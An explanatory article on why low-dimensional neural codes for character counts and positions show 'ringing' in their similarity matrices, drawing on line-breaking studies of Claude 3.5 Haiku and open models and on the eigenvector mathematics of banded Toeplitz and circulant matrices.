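# Why low-dimensional codes for counts and positions show ringing

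## Counts as vectors and the table of their similarities

Some neural networks represent each count or position as a vector, and ringing is a pattern in how the similarity between these vectors changes with distance. The vectors for neighbouring numbers point in nearly the same direction. Vectors for numbers further apart point in partly opposite directions, and at still larger distances the vectors become similar again. Researchers have found this pattern in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The leading explanation is that it arises from the geometry of fitting many vectors into few dimensions.

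### One vector per count

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. McCormick (2025) likens the vector to an assembly line, borrowing a diagram from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 coordinates, and larger models use thousands.

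The best-studied example of a count comes from line breaking. Emails, source code and scanned books often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, does this. They define the character count at a token as the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own characters. The model receives each token as an integer that doesn't specify the token's length, so it has to work out the count.

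No coordinate of the residual stream carries the label "count". To isolate the count, researchers collect many tokens that share it and average their vectors. If X_v is the set of tokens with count v, and h_x is the residual-stream vector of token x at some chosen layer, the mean vector is

μ_v = (1/|X_v|) Σ h_x, summed over all x in X_v.

Anything that varies independently of the count, such as the topic of the text, tends to average out to the same background for every v. Gurnee and colleagues computed these averages for counts 1 to 150, on prose they had rewrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the same range in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

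Averaging hides the scatter of single tokens around their mean, so 150 tidy mean vectors can summarise quite noisy data. The means also reflect anything else that varies with the count. For instance, a count of 140 occurs only in text with very wide lines, so the mean vector for 140 also reflects line width.

### Similarity, rank and principal components

We can introduce the tools with four counts, each represented as a two-dimensional vector. Count 1 is at (1, 0), count 2 at (0.5, 0.87), count 3 at (−0.5, 0.87) and count 4 at (−1, 0). All four vectors have length one, and neighbors are 60 degrees apart on a half circle.

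The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one. It equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. The similarity matrix lists the value for every pair:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
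| **2** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **3** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **4** | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each entry in the table depends only on the lag, the difference between the two counts. Mathematicians call a table of inner products a Gram matrix. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses Gram matrices to compare the vectors inside small language models with an idealised pattern of similarity. The same kind of comparison is central to ringing.

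The rank of the matrix is the number of dimensions the vectors span. The table has four rows, but row 3 equals row 2 minus row 1, and row 4 is row 1 with its signs reversed. Rows 1 and 2 therefore determine the other two, and the rank is 2, as expected for vectors in a plane.

An eigenvector of the matrix is a nonzero list of numbers, one per count, that multiplication by the matrix only scales. Multiplying the matrix by the list (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) gives (2.5, 1.25, −1.25, −2.5), which is the same list times 2.5, so its eigenvalue is 2.5. The list (0, 1, 1, 0) is another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.5, and the two remaining eigenvalues are zero. The number of nonzero eigenvalues equals the matrix's rank.

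We can also recover the vectors from the table's eigenvectors by scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first becomes (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1), the horizontal coordinates of the four counts, and the second becomes (0, 0.87, 0.87, 0), their vertical coordinates. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue therefore accounts for a large part of the table. Truncation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and drops the others. Dropping the second eigenvector here would flatten the half circle onto a line.

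Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It amounts to subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one, then doing the same calculation on inner products. In the example, the eigenvalues become 2.5 and 0.75, so the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance and the second for 23%.

Subtracting the mean also changes the similarities. The cosine similarity between counts 1 and 3 moves from −0.5 to −0.95, and between counts 1 and 4 from −1 to −0.68. Similarity previously fell steadily with the lag, but now it rises at the end, even though the shape of the half circle hasn't changed. Anyone reading a published similarity matrix therefore needs to know whether its makers subtracted the mean.

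### Three ways to encode 150 counts

The choice between encodings came up in vision models before line breaking. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked how a network might represent the orientation of a curve in an image. One unit could hold the angle, two units could hold its sine and cosine, or many units could each respond to a limited range of angles. For 150 character counts, the corresponding options are a single ray, 150 separate directions, and a curve in a few dimensions.

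If the counts lie on a single ray, the vector for count n is n times a fixed vector. All the cosine similarities equal 1, so the cosine matrix has rank 1 and only a vector's length encodes its count. To keep counts 41 and 42 apart despite noise, the step between them has to exceed some minimum. That step is also the length of the vector for 1, and the vector for 150 is 150 times as long. A smaller step shortens the vectors but makes neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

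Transformers make the problem worse by rescaling the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it. Suppose the rest of the stream adds a vector that is perpendicular to the ray and one step long. After rescaling, count 1 is 45 degrees from that vector, count 2 is 63 degrees from it, and counts 149 and 150 are less than 0.003 degrees apart. Better placements exist, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that a straight line covers at most half a turn once everything has length one, so 150 counts would average at most 1.2 degrees per step.

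A ray also works poorly for comparisons. Attention, the mechanism by which one token's vector draws on those of earlier tokens, scores pairs of vectors by inner products. If a model encoded both the current count and the line width along one ray, a count of 42 would score 42 × 45 = 1,890 against a width of 45 but 42 × 60 = 2,520 against a width of 60, even though 45 is the closer match. Length may also already represent something else. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah proposed that a vector's length should express how strongly a property is present, and its direction which value the property has. Cosine similarity fits this proposal because it ignores length.

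Something like a compressed line occurs in practice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the average vector for each character position in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. In early layers the positions lie along a line, squeezed together at one end and hardly distinct. In layers 18 and 22 they form a smooth spiral.

If each of the 150 counts has its own orthogonal direction, the similarity matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is 150 and all its eigenvalues equal 1, so dropping any dimension would lose the same amount of information. In GPT-2 small, this code would use a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions to represent one number. It also makes every error equally bad, because an estimate that is off by one character gives a vector orthogonal to the correct one, just as an estimate that is off by 100 does. Gurnee and colleagues reject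 the code because it uses too many dimensions and is sensitive to noise.

A better target between these two is a code in which each count's vector is similar to those of nearby counts and orthogonal to all the rest. The similarity matrix of such a code is banded, with large entries near the diagonal and zeros away from it. We can then use the inner product of two vectors to tell whether their counts are close.

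A banded code is easy to build if the number of dimensions is not limited. In a row of 156 slots, count n can fill slots n to n + 6 equally. Neighbouring counts then share six of their seven slots and have a cosine similarity of 0.86. Counts six apart share one slot, and counts seven or more apart share none. But each new count fills a slot that no earlier count used, so no vector is a combination of the earlier ones, and the rank is 150 again. Any code with this band needs at least 22 dimensions, whatever the values inside the band, because the 22 counts 1, 8, 15 and so on up to 148 must all be at right angles to one another.

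That leaves the curve in a few dimensions, and how many it needs depends on what later layers have to read from it. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, note that an arc in two dimensions is enough if a layer only has to recover the value itself by a linear projection. Richer functions of the value need more dimensions. In their construction, reading off all polynomials up to order p takes p + 2 dimensions. Testing whether the count is about 42 requires one of these richer functions, because the output should be high near 42 and low on both sides.

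In a simple five-dimensional example, each count n has an angle θ = 2.4n degrees, so 150 counts go once around a circle and 150 is next to 1. Real counts do not wrap around, but the circle makes the arithmetic simpler. The vector for n has the coordinates 1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ and √2 sin 2θ, all divided by √5 so that its length is one. If the angles of two counts differ by φ, their similarity is (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5. The vectors for neighbouring counts are 3.4 degrees apart, nearly three times the best average on a ray, because the curve bends, which fits more length onto the unit sphere.

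The codes compare as follows, with cosine similarity at five lags:

| Code | Rank | Lag 1 | Lag 7 | Lag 30 | Lag 44 | Lag 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ray | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate directions | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Band of seven slots | 150 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-dimensional curve | 5 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.20 |

The curve uses one-thirtieth as many dimensions as the band. Its central stripe is much wider. Beyond the stripe, the similarity falls to −0.25 and then rises to 0.20, whereas the band's similarity there is zero.

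### Ripple and ringing

Ripple is the waviness of the path that the vectors trace in space, while ringing is a pattern in the similarity matrix, where similarity falls below zero and then rises again as the lag grows. Gurnee and colleagues take the term "ringing" from signal processing, where it means an oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

Ripple shows up in PCA plots with enough dimensions. Modell and colleagues looked at vectors for months and weekdays in Mistral 7B, another open model. The first two principal components show something like a flat ring, and the third shows that the ring weaves up and down. Olah had warned in Anthropic's 2024 update against treating such later components as noise, since they may give the curve the right distances.

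A wavy plot does not prove ringing; one has to look at the similarities, including those at large lags. For example, adding a small, faster wave to a circle can give the coordinates cos θ, sin θ, 0.2 cos 3θ and 0.2 sin 3θ. This path undulates three times per turn, but the similarity between its points falls steadily from 1 to −1 as the lag grows to half a turn, the largest lag on a closed circle. Similarities can also ring when the curve has no ripple. If 150 counts are wound twice around a flat circle, counts 37 or 38 apart are nearly opposite, while counts 75 apart coincide.

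General theory is also least informative at large lags. Modell and colleagues assume that cosine similarity depends on the distance between two values when that distance is small, and they prove that length along the curve is then proportional to the difference in value. This result constrains entries near the diagonal but not distant ones, so ringing needs a separate explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues offer an explanation for the ringing. A code in which each count resembles only its neighbours has a banded similarity matrix and needs many dimensions. With only a few available, the closest approximation to that matrix keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are slow waves along the range of counts. A sum of a few slow waves cannot drop to zero and stay there, so the similarity overshoots into negative values and swings back.

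## What was measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

The truncation argument is meant to explain a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how the model breaks lines. Their measurements are still the most detailed for any count in a language model. Other researchers have since looked for the same geometry in open models, but they mostly haven't measured the similarities where ringing would appear.

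### The line-breaking task

To predict a line break, a model needs the current character count, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the width is 50 and the unfinished line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters with its space and full stop, bringing the line to 52, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 47 characters with its space and full stop, and the model continues on the same line.

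The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. The width is at least the length of each finished line, and less than the length that line would have had with the next word, which didn't fit.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped their prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, putting each newline at the last word boundary within the limit. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

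### Reading the count from the residual stream

A probe is a small model fitted to a network's internal vectors to predict some quantity. The simplest one here is a linear regression, which estimates the count as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. The regression fitted after layer 1 (layer numbers start at 0) has an R² of 0.985, so it explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. If each width contributes a similar number of tokens, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, and this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 4 characters.

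Such a good linear fit could come from counts on a line or on a helix that climbs steadily along one axis, because in both cases position along a single axis is enough to predict the count.

Gurnee and colleagues applied PCA to the 150 average vectors from layer 2. The first six components capture 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The model uses this six-dimensional subspace, since changing the count within it changes where the model breaks the line.

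They also trained a classifier with one probe vector for each of the 150 counts, which scores a token against every vector and converts the scores into probabilities. Its root mean squared error is 5 characters, close to what the linear fit implies. Six components capture only 82% of the variance of these probe vectors, compared with 95% for the averages. This is probably because a classifier has to distinguish adjacent counts such as 42 and 43, so it gives extra weight to directions in which the averages differ only slightly. Fitted weights also tend to be noisier than averages over many tokens.

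A fourth description comes from sparse features. Researchers train a second network, here a crosscoder, to approximate each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. The crosscoder is not given character counts, but among the 10 million features in Haiku's dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose average activation varied strongly and smoothly with the count. One responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55, and another to roughly 45 to 65.

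For most counts, two of these features are active, one weakening as the next strengthens. Adding up their decoder vectors reproduces the curve of averages quite closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Later features cover wider ranges than earlier ones, a dilation that the probes also show. Similarity in Haiku therefore depends on the counts themselves as well as on the lag, so the matrix is only roughly Toeplitz.

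Dictionaries of different sizes yielded features with very similar ranges, including the widening, so the ten features are less likely to be an arbitrary division of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line serves as an anchor for the features. The features don't divide the curve perfectly cleanly. Three of them respond to counts of about 20 to 45, but one of these responds more strongly on wide lines and another responds more strongly near the end of a line.

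### Off-diagonal stripes

The ringing first appears in the probe responses. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the response of each of the 150 probes over tokens with each count and arranged the results in a table. The diagonal is bright because each probe responds most to its own count. Two fainter bands lie on each side of the diagonal, so a probe's response falls as the count moves away from its own, then partly recovers.

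The cosine similarities also show ringing, whether computed between the average vectors, the probe vectors or the decoder vectors. All three sets come from one network, so they aren't independent replications. However, the decoder vectors come from training without count labels, so their ringing can't be a by-product of averaging by count or of fitting a classifier. The ten decoder vectors sample the pattern coarsely, but decoders from dictionaries of other sizes show ringing too.

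Gurnee and colleagues don't specify whether they subtracted the overall mean before computing the cosines of the average vectors. They probably did, since all 150 averages share a background from the rest of the text, and leaving it in would push every similarity towards 1. Subtracting the mean guarantees some negative entries in any similarity matrix, but not that the similarity becomes positive again at larger lags.

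Ringing also occurs for other quantities in Haiku. In large Markdown tables, probes for the row and column numbers have cosine similarities that ring, and their vectors trace a curve like the seam of a baseball. The embedding vectors, which the model starts with, show a related ripple for token lengths from 1 to 14 characters. Their first two components form a circle and the third oscillates, and together the three account for 70% of the variance.

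### Sharpening from layer to layer

Haiku builds its character count in stages. In layer 0, five attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) produce most of the count. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the newline and an average token length of about four characters, corrected for longer or shorter tokens. Errors in such an estimate would tend to accumulate along the line, which may contribute to dilation. The average output of a single head lies almost on a ray, so a curve forms only when the outputs of several heads are added.

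The heads in layer 1 do something similar, but they can also use the estimate from layer 0, and their outputs are already curved. The five main heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the two layers together reach 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues then trained probes after each of layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and compared their similarity matrices, taking cross-sections at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. The central peak narrows and the secondary rings rise with each layer.

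In Haiku, the rings grow as the peak narrows, which is what one would expect if the number of dimensions is limited. A model with dimensions to spare could narrow the peak and leave every distant similarity at zero, as in the banded code with one slot per count. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same relation between peak width and ring height in a simulation of particles on a sphere. However, they plot the Haiku curves without giving figures for the widths or heights, so we can't check whether the rings grow by the amount that truncation predicts.

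### Fixed waves compared with principal components

If truncation causes the ringing, the count curve should be close to a sum of a few waves. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by describing the curve with Fourier components, which are sines and cosines of fixed frequency along the range of counts. The Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than an equal number of principal components, which explain as much variance as any set of directions of that size can.

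Dilation accounts for part of the gap. Suppose a coordinate of the curve oscillates with a period of 60 characters near the start of the line and 90 near the end. A wave with a fixed period of 75 drifts out of step at both ends, so approximating the coordinate takes several fixed-period waves, while one principal component can have the stretched shape. The ends of the range may also contribute. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles over the 150 counts returns to its starting value, but the vectors for counts 1 and 150 may differ.

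The small gap supports the wave description of Haiku's curve, but it is weaker evidence about where the waves come from, because a few slow waves can approximate almost any smooth curve, including one that didn't come from a banded target.

### The same task in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for a representation of the character count in seven open-weight models. They took 1,000 web documents without newlines and wrapped them all at 150 characters. At every layer, they fitted a linear probe for the number of characters since the last newline. At the layer where the probe did best, they averaged the vectors for each count and applied PCA to the averages.

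| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of the models have a recognisable count, but it is less precise than Haiku's. With every line wrapped at 150 characters, the counts have a standard deviation of about 43, so the R² values correspond to typical errors of about 16 characters for Gemma 2, 20 for Llama and 35 for GPT-2. The best layer also comes later than in Haiku, where the linear probe already does very well after layer 1.

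The four sizes of GPT-2 predicted only 12.3% to 19.7% of the newlines correctly. Pythia 410M, from a family of small research models, reached 63.8% although it is smaller than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky attribute the difference to training data, particularly how much wrapped text a model was trained on. A model can perform well without a good probe score. The Gemma 3 models all predicted at least 63.9% of the newlines, even though the probe for Gemma 3 4B reached only 0.491.

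Gemma 3 4B also shows why the last column of the table is a poor measure of precision. Three components capture 98.2% of the variance of its averages, the highest share in the table, but single tokens scatter widely around those averages.

Todd and colleagues made a second measurement of Llama and also found the best linear probe at layer 5, with an R² of 0.86. Their probe excluded counts below 20, which may explain its higher score. They also found that three components hold 96.8% of the variance of the averages. In their plots, two of these components rotate as the count grows and the third rises almost steadily, so the curve is a helix.

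Neither team reports a similarity matrix for the counts. Sinii and Balagansky plot probe scores, newline probabilities, explained variance, PCA curves and the activations of sparse features. Many of those features have a hill-shaped response to the count, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62. The peaks of the 20 features that vary most with position cover almost the whole line. This resembles the family of features in Haiku, but it can't reveal sidelobes, because feature activations are never negative and a trough below zero would appear as zero. Their reproduction confirms the curve in several model families but doesn't test for ringing.

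### What three components leave room for

The PCA results limit what a similarity matrix for Llama could look like. On an idealised helix, the 150 counts go once around a circle of radius 1 while climbing by 1 in total. After we subtract the mean, the similarity between count 1 and later counts falls to −0.90 about halfway along and returns to 0.60 at count 150. If we stretch the helix until all three components have equal variance, the similarity falls to −0.70 and climbs back only to −0.19.

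In both versions, similarity recovers only in the corners of the matrix, which compare counts near the start with counts near the end. No count is more than half a turn from count 75, so its similarity falls towards both ends of the line with almost no recovery. In Haiku, the stripes run alongside the diagonal, and the cross-sections at 60 and 90 also have secondary rings. Rings in the middle of the range need faster waves, which require additional components.

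In Llama, the components after the third account for 2.9% of the variance of the average vectors at layer 5. If this remainder is spread evenly over the counts, it can change any cosine similarity by about 0.03 at most. Sidelobes like Haiku's would therefore be very faint in these vectors. They could be stronger elsewhere in the model, since a later attention head can amplify directions with little variance.

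Haiku may have more components because it represents the count more precisely, but the reason is not settled. A model that represents the count only to within 15 or 20 characters gains little from a narrow peak, and slow waves are enough to produce a broad one. The probe scores fit this explanation, although a linear probe can understate how much information a curved code contains.

The other possible explanation is that Haiku's averages cover 28 line widths, so some of the extra variance may reflect the width instead of the count. The T-Tech data has a single width of 150, so this can't happen there. Running Haiku's 28 widths through Llama would help separate the two explanations. T-Tech's code is public, so computing the missing similarity matrices should take little extra work.

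### Similarities in other counting tasks

One open model does show a similarity curve that falls and rises again, though on another task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks the distance to a target length. Each prompt contained random strings of letters and digits, all the same length, so that the model could work out where the next string should end. Lengths ranged from 5 to 49 characters across prompts.

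An attention head compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector computed from each earlier token. In three heads of layer 18, Dunefsky and colleagues compared keys from the end of a finished string, which represent its length, with queries from each position in the next string. The cosine similarity is highest where position and length match in two of the heads, and slightly offset from there in the third. The similarity drops as position and length move apart, then rises slightly where they differ most.

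Dunefsky and colleagues identify this with the ringing in Haiku. The two patterns do resemble each other, but the evidence here is weaker. They first subtracted the mean key and the mean query, and subtracting a mean can by itself make similarity rise at the largest lags, as in the example of the half circle with four counts. A helix with a single turn could also produce a slight rise near the corners.

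Not every ordered quantity in a language model has this kind of geometry. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. For bracket depth in the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 has its own direction, while the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, with no trough or recovery in similarity. The probes for depth also generalised poorly, with 53% to 57% accuracy on new tokens, so the models may not represent the deeper levels as distinct values.

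Table columns are a closer comparison, because Haiku's column probes show ringing. In the models that Bassi and Tomar studied, a single component holds more than 90% of the variance between the column averages in the middle and later layers. A code so close to one-dimensional can show little ringing. However, their tables had only nine columns, and distinguishing nine values takes much less resolution than distinguishing 150.

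## Why the eigenvectors of a banded similarity matrix are waves

The effect of truncating a banded similarity matrix depends on the shape of its eigenvectors. When the values lie on a circle, the eigenvectors are exactly sines and cosines. When the values lie on a line, as character counts do, the eigenvectors are exactly sines and cosines for a few special matrices and approximately so for many others. The lowest-frequency waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, but not for every band.

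### Values on a circle

When n values are spaced evenly around a circle and any two values d steps apart have similarity s(d), the similarity matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Relabeling every value as the next one around the circle leaves the matrix unchanged. So if a list of n numbers is an eigenvector, shifting the list one place around the circle also gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

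This symmetry suggests trying lists that change only by a constant factor ρ when shifted one place. Gray makes this guess in *Toeplitz and Circulant Matrices* and shows that it works. Such a list has entries 1, ρ, ρ² and so on, and it must return to its start after n places, so ρⁿ = 1. The solutions are the complex numbers ρ = e^(2πim/n), where m is a whole number. The real and imaginary parts of their powers are cosines and sines that complete m cycles around the circle, which are the waves of the discrete Fourier transform.

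The result can also be checked without complex numbers. Let θ = 2πm/n be the angle by which the wave advances per step, and give value j the entry cos θj. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each entry with a weighted sum of the entries around it. The two entries d steps away contribute

s(d) [cos θ(j − d) + cos θ(j + d)] = 2 s(d) cos θd · cos θj.

Every contribution is a multiple of cos θj, so the sum is too, and the same works for sin θj. For a band that reaches less than halfway round the circle, the eigenvalue is

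f(θ) = s(0) + 2 s(1) cos θ + 2 s(2) cos 2θ + …,

where the sum stops at the edge of the band. These eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the similarity function.

As Gray points out, all circulant matrices of the same size share their eigenvectors. Changing the width or shape of the band therefore changes only the eigenvalues, which set the weight of each wave.

A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have the same eigenvalue, so most eigenvectors come in pairs. The exceptions are the constant list and, if n is even, the list that alternates between 1 and −1. The five-dimensional curve for 150 counts used the constant and the pairs with one and two cycles. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) notes that if two frequencies have equal eigenvalues, an eigenvector can combine waves of both. In the extreme case, a code with a separate direction for each value,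 every list is an eigenvector and waves have no special status.

If we rotate each pair by its own angle θ, the vector for every value moves onto the vector for the next value. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a single linear map can't do this for most strongly curved codes. It can for Haiku's code, and one attention head uses such a map to match each character count with a slightly larger line width, so the head responds when a line is almost full.

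### The simplest band on a line

On a line, count 1 has no neighbour below it and the highest count has none above it. The simplest band on a line is a tridiagonal Toeplitz matrix, with a on the diagonal, b directly beside it and zeros elsewhere. A list v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ if every row satisfies

b v_(j−1) + a v_j + b v_(j+1) = λ v_j.

The sine wave v_j = sin θj satisfies the eigenvector equation in every interior row, for any θ. Because sin θ(j − 1) + sin θ(j + 1) = 2 cos θ sin θj, the left side, av_j + b(v_{j−1} + v_{j+1}), equals (a + 2b cos θ) sin θj, so λ = a + 2b cos θ.

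Only the first and last rows restrict θ. The first row has no term for v_0, which makes no difference because sin 0 = 0. The last row has no term for v_(n+1), which makes no difference only if sin θ(n + 1) = 0. So θ must be πk/(n + 1) for a whole number k from 1 to n, and the result is

v_j = sin(πjk/(n + 1)), with eigenvalue λ_k = a + 2b cos(πk/(n + 1)).

These are n different eigenvalues, so there are no other eigenvectors to find. For four counts with a = 1 and b = 0.5, they are:

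| k | Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.59, 0.95, 0.95, 0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.95, −0.59, −0.59, 0.95 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59, −0.95, 0.95, −0.59 | 3 |

The eigenvalue falls as the number of sign changes rises, because b is positive and cos θ falls as θ grows from 0 to π.

A tridiagonal matrix can't represent very similar neighbours. With a = 1 and 150 counts, b can barely exceed 0.5, because a larger b would give the highest-frequency waves negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of inner products never has. A code whose neighbouring counts have a similarity of 0.86 therefore needs a wider band.

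### Sines, cosines and the ends of the line

A small change at the ends turns the sines into cosines. Consider the path graph, in which a link joins each value to the next one along the line. Its Laplacian is the matrix with each value's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. The diagonal is therefore 2 everywhere except at the two ends, where it is 1. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are

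v_j = cos(πk(j − ½)/n) and 2 − 2 cos(πk/n), for k from 0 to n − 1.

Strang (1999), in *The Discrete Cosine Transform*, verifies this in the same way as for the sines. With θ = πk/n, the interior rows follow from

−cos θ(j − 3/2) + 2 cos θ(j − ½) − cos θ(j + ½) = (2 − 2 cos θ) cos θ(j − ½).

The first row of the Laplacian is 1, −1 instead of −1, 2, −1. It gives the same result as an interior row would if the missing value v_0 equaled v_1. The cosine meets this condition because cos(−θ/2) = cos(θ/2), and setting θ = πk/n meets the matching condition at the other end.

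The sine family is zero just beyond each end, while the cosine family continues there as a mirror image. Adding b to the first and last diagonal entries of the tridiagonal matrix changes its eigenvectors from sines to cosines. In the example with four counts, the diagonal becomes 1.5, 1, 1, 1.5. The leading eigenvector is then constant instead of arched, and the eigenvalues are 2, 1.71, 1 and 0.29.

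The heat kernel turns the Laplacian into a similarity matrix. Its (i, j) entry is the amount of heat that reaches value j when one unit starts at value i and spreads along the path for a time t. These entries are all positive, whereas the Laplacian's entries for neighbouring values are negative. The spreading multiplies each Laplacian eigenvector by e^(−tμ), where μ is its eigenvalue, so the heat kernel has the same cosine eigenvectors. The slowest wave, which has the smallest eigenvalue in the Laplacian, now has the largest.

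For 150 values and t = 18, heat that starts in the middle spreads with a standard deviation of 6 counts, and the kernel's entries at lag 18 are about 1% of those on the diagonal. The eigenvalue is 1 for the constant eigenvector, 0.82 for k = 5, 0.46 for k = 10 and 0.04 for k = 20.

Heat can't escape past the ends of the path, so the first and last diagonal entries are about twice as large as those in the middle. Cosine similarity removes this difference, but the eigenvectors are then only approximately cosines.

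Strang derives eight cosine transforms from different conditions at the two ends, and mentions eight sine transforms that arise in the same way. *Eigenfunction & Eigenvalue Gallery* plots eight of these and the periodic case. The cosine transform used in JPEG consists of the eigenvectors of the path-graph Laplacian. The transform's inventors derived it in 1974 as an approximation to the eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries decay exponentially with the lag.

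The two ends can also differ from each other. In their work on random walks, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 beside it, except for a 1 in the bottom right corner. The exact eigenvectors are zero beyond one end and mirrored at the other:

| Matrix | Condition at the ends | Eigenvectors | Angle θ per step |
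|---|---|---|---|
| Circulant | wraps around | cos θj and sin θj | 2πm/n |
| Tridiagonal Toeplitz | zero beyond both | sin θj | πk/(n + 1), from k = 1 |
| Path-graph Laplacian | mirrored at both | cos θ(j − ½) | πk/n, from k = 0 |
| One corner changed | zero beyond one, mirrored at the other | sin θj | π(k − ½)/(n + ½), from k = 1 |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein treat their matrix as circulant for large n and give its eigenvalues as 2[1 − cos(πk/n)]. For the slowest wave in a long walk, this is about four times the exact value. Subtracting the mean, as PCA does, makes their formula exact because it effectively replaces the matrix with the path-graph Laplacian. The conditions at the ends matter most for the slowest waves, which truncation keeps.

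### Wider bands and Szegő's theorem

When the band reaches w counts to each side, the interior rows work as they do on the circle, so multiplying a wave by the matrix scales it by f(θ) in those rows. The first w and last w rows lack some of their terms. The tridiagonal matrix has one missing term at each end, and the right frequency makes that term zero. A wider band has w missing places at each end, and a single wave can't be zero at all of them.

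The eigenvectors are therefore close to waves in the middle of the range but deviate from them near the ends. Gray explains that the circle and the line lead to essentially the same equation with different boundary conditions, and describes exact solutions for the line as "usually intractable". When the matrix has a wide band, its slowly varying eigenvectors resemble sines that would reach zero a little beyond the ends of the range.

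If each of 150 counts occupies a band of seven slots, two counts that differ by d have similarity 1 − d/7 for d up to 6 and zero for larger d. The wave equation can fail in only 12 of the similarity matrix's 150 rows, and filling in 42 of its 22,500 entries, all in two corners, would make it circulant.

Szegő's theorem describes what this resemblance implies for the eigenvalues. Suppose the absolute values of s(d) have a finite sum over all lags, as they do for any band. For every continuous function F, as n grows,

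(1/n) Σ F(λ_k) → (1/2π) ∫ F(f(θ)) dθ,

where the sum covers all n eigenvalues and the integral runs from 0 to 2π. In other words, the eigenvalues of a large Toeplitz matrix are distributed like the values of f at evenly spaced frequencies. Gray also proves that they all lie between the minimum and maximum of f, and that the largest approaches the maximum.

The theorem is quite accurate for 150 counts. With F(x) = x², it predicts a mean squared eigenvalue of 4.71 for the seven-slot band, which is exact on the circle and close to the exact value of 4.66 on the line. It also predicts that about 13% of the eigenvalues, or 19 of the 150, exceed half the maximum.

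However, a six-dimensional code keeps only 6 of the 150 eigenvalues, and those 6 could be far from their predicted values without much effect on the average over all 150. Separate results cover the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and *Asymptotics of eigenvalues of large symmetric Toeplitz matrices with smooth simple-loop symbols* (2019) calls these results well known. Formulas for every individual eigenvalue are more recent and need further conditions. In the basic case, f must be smooth and have just one maximum and one minimum per period.

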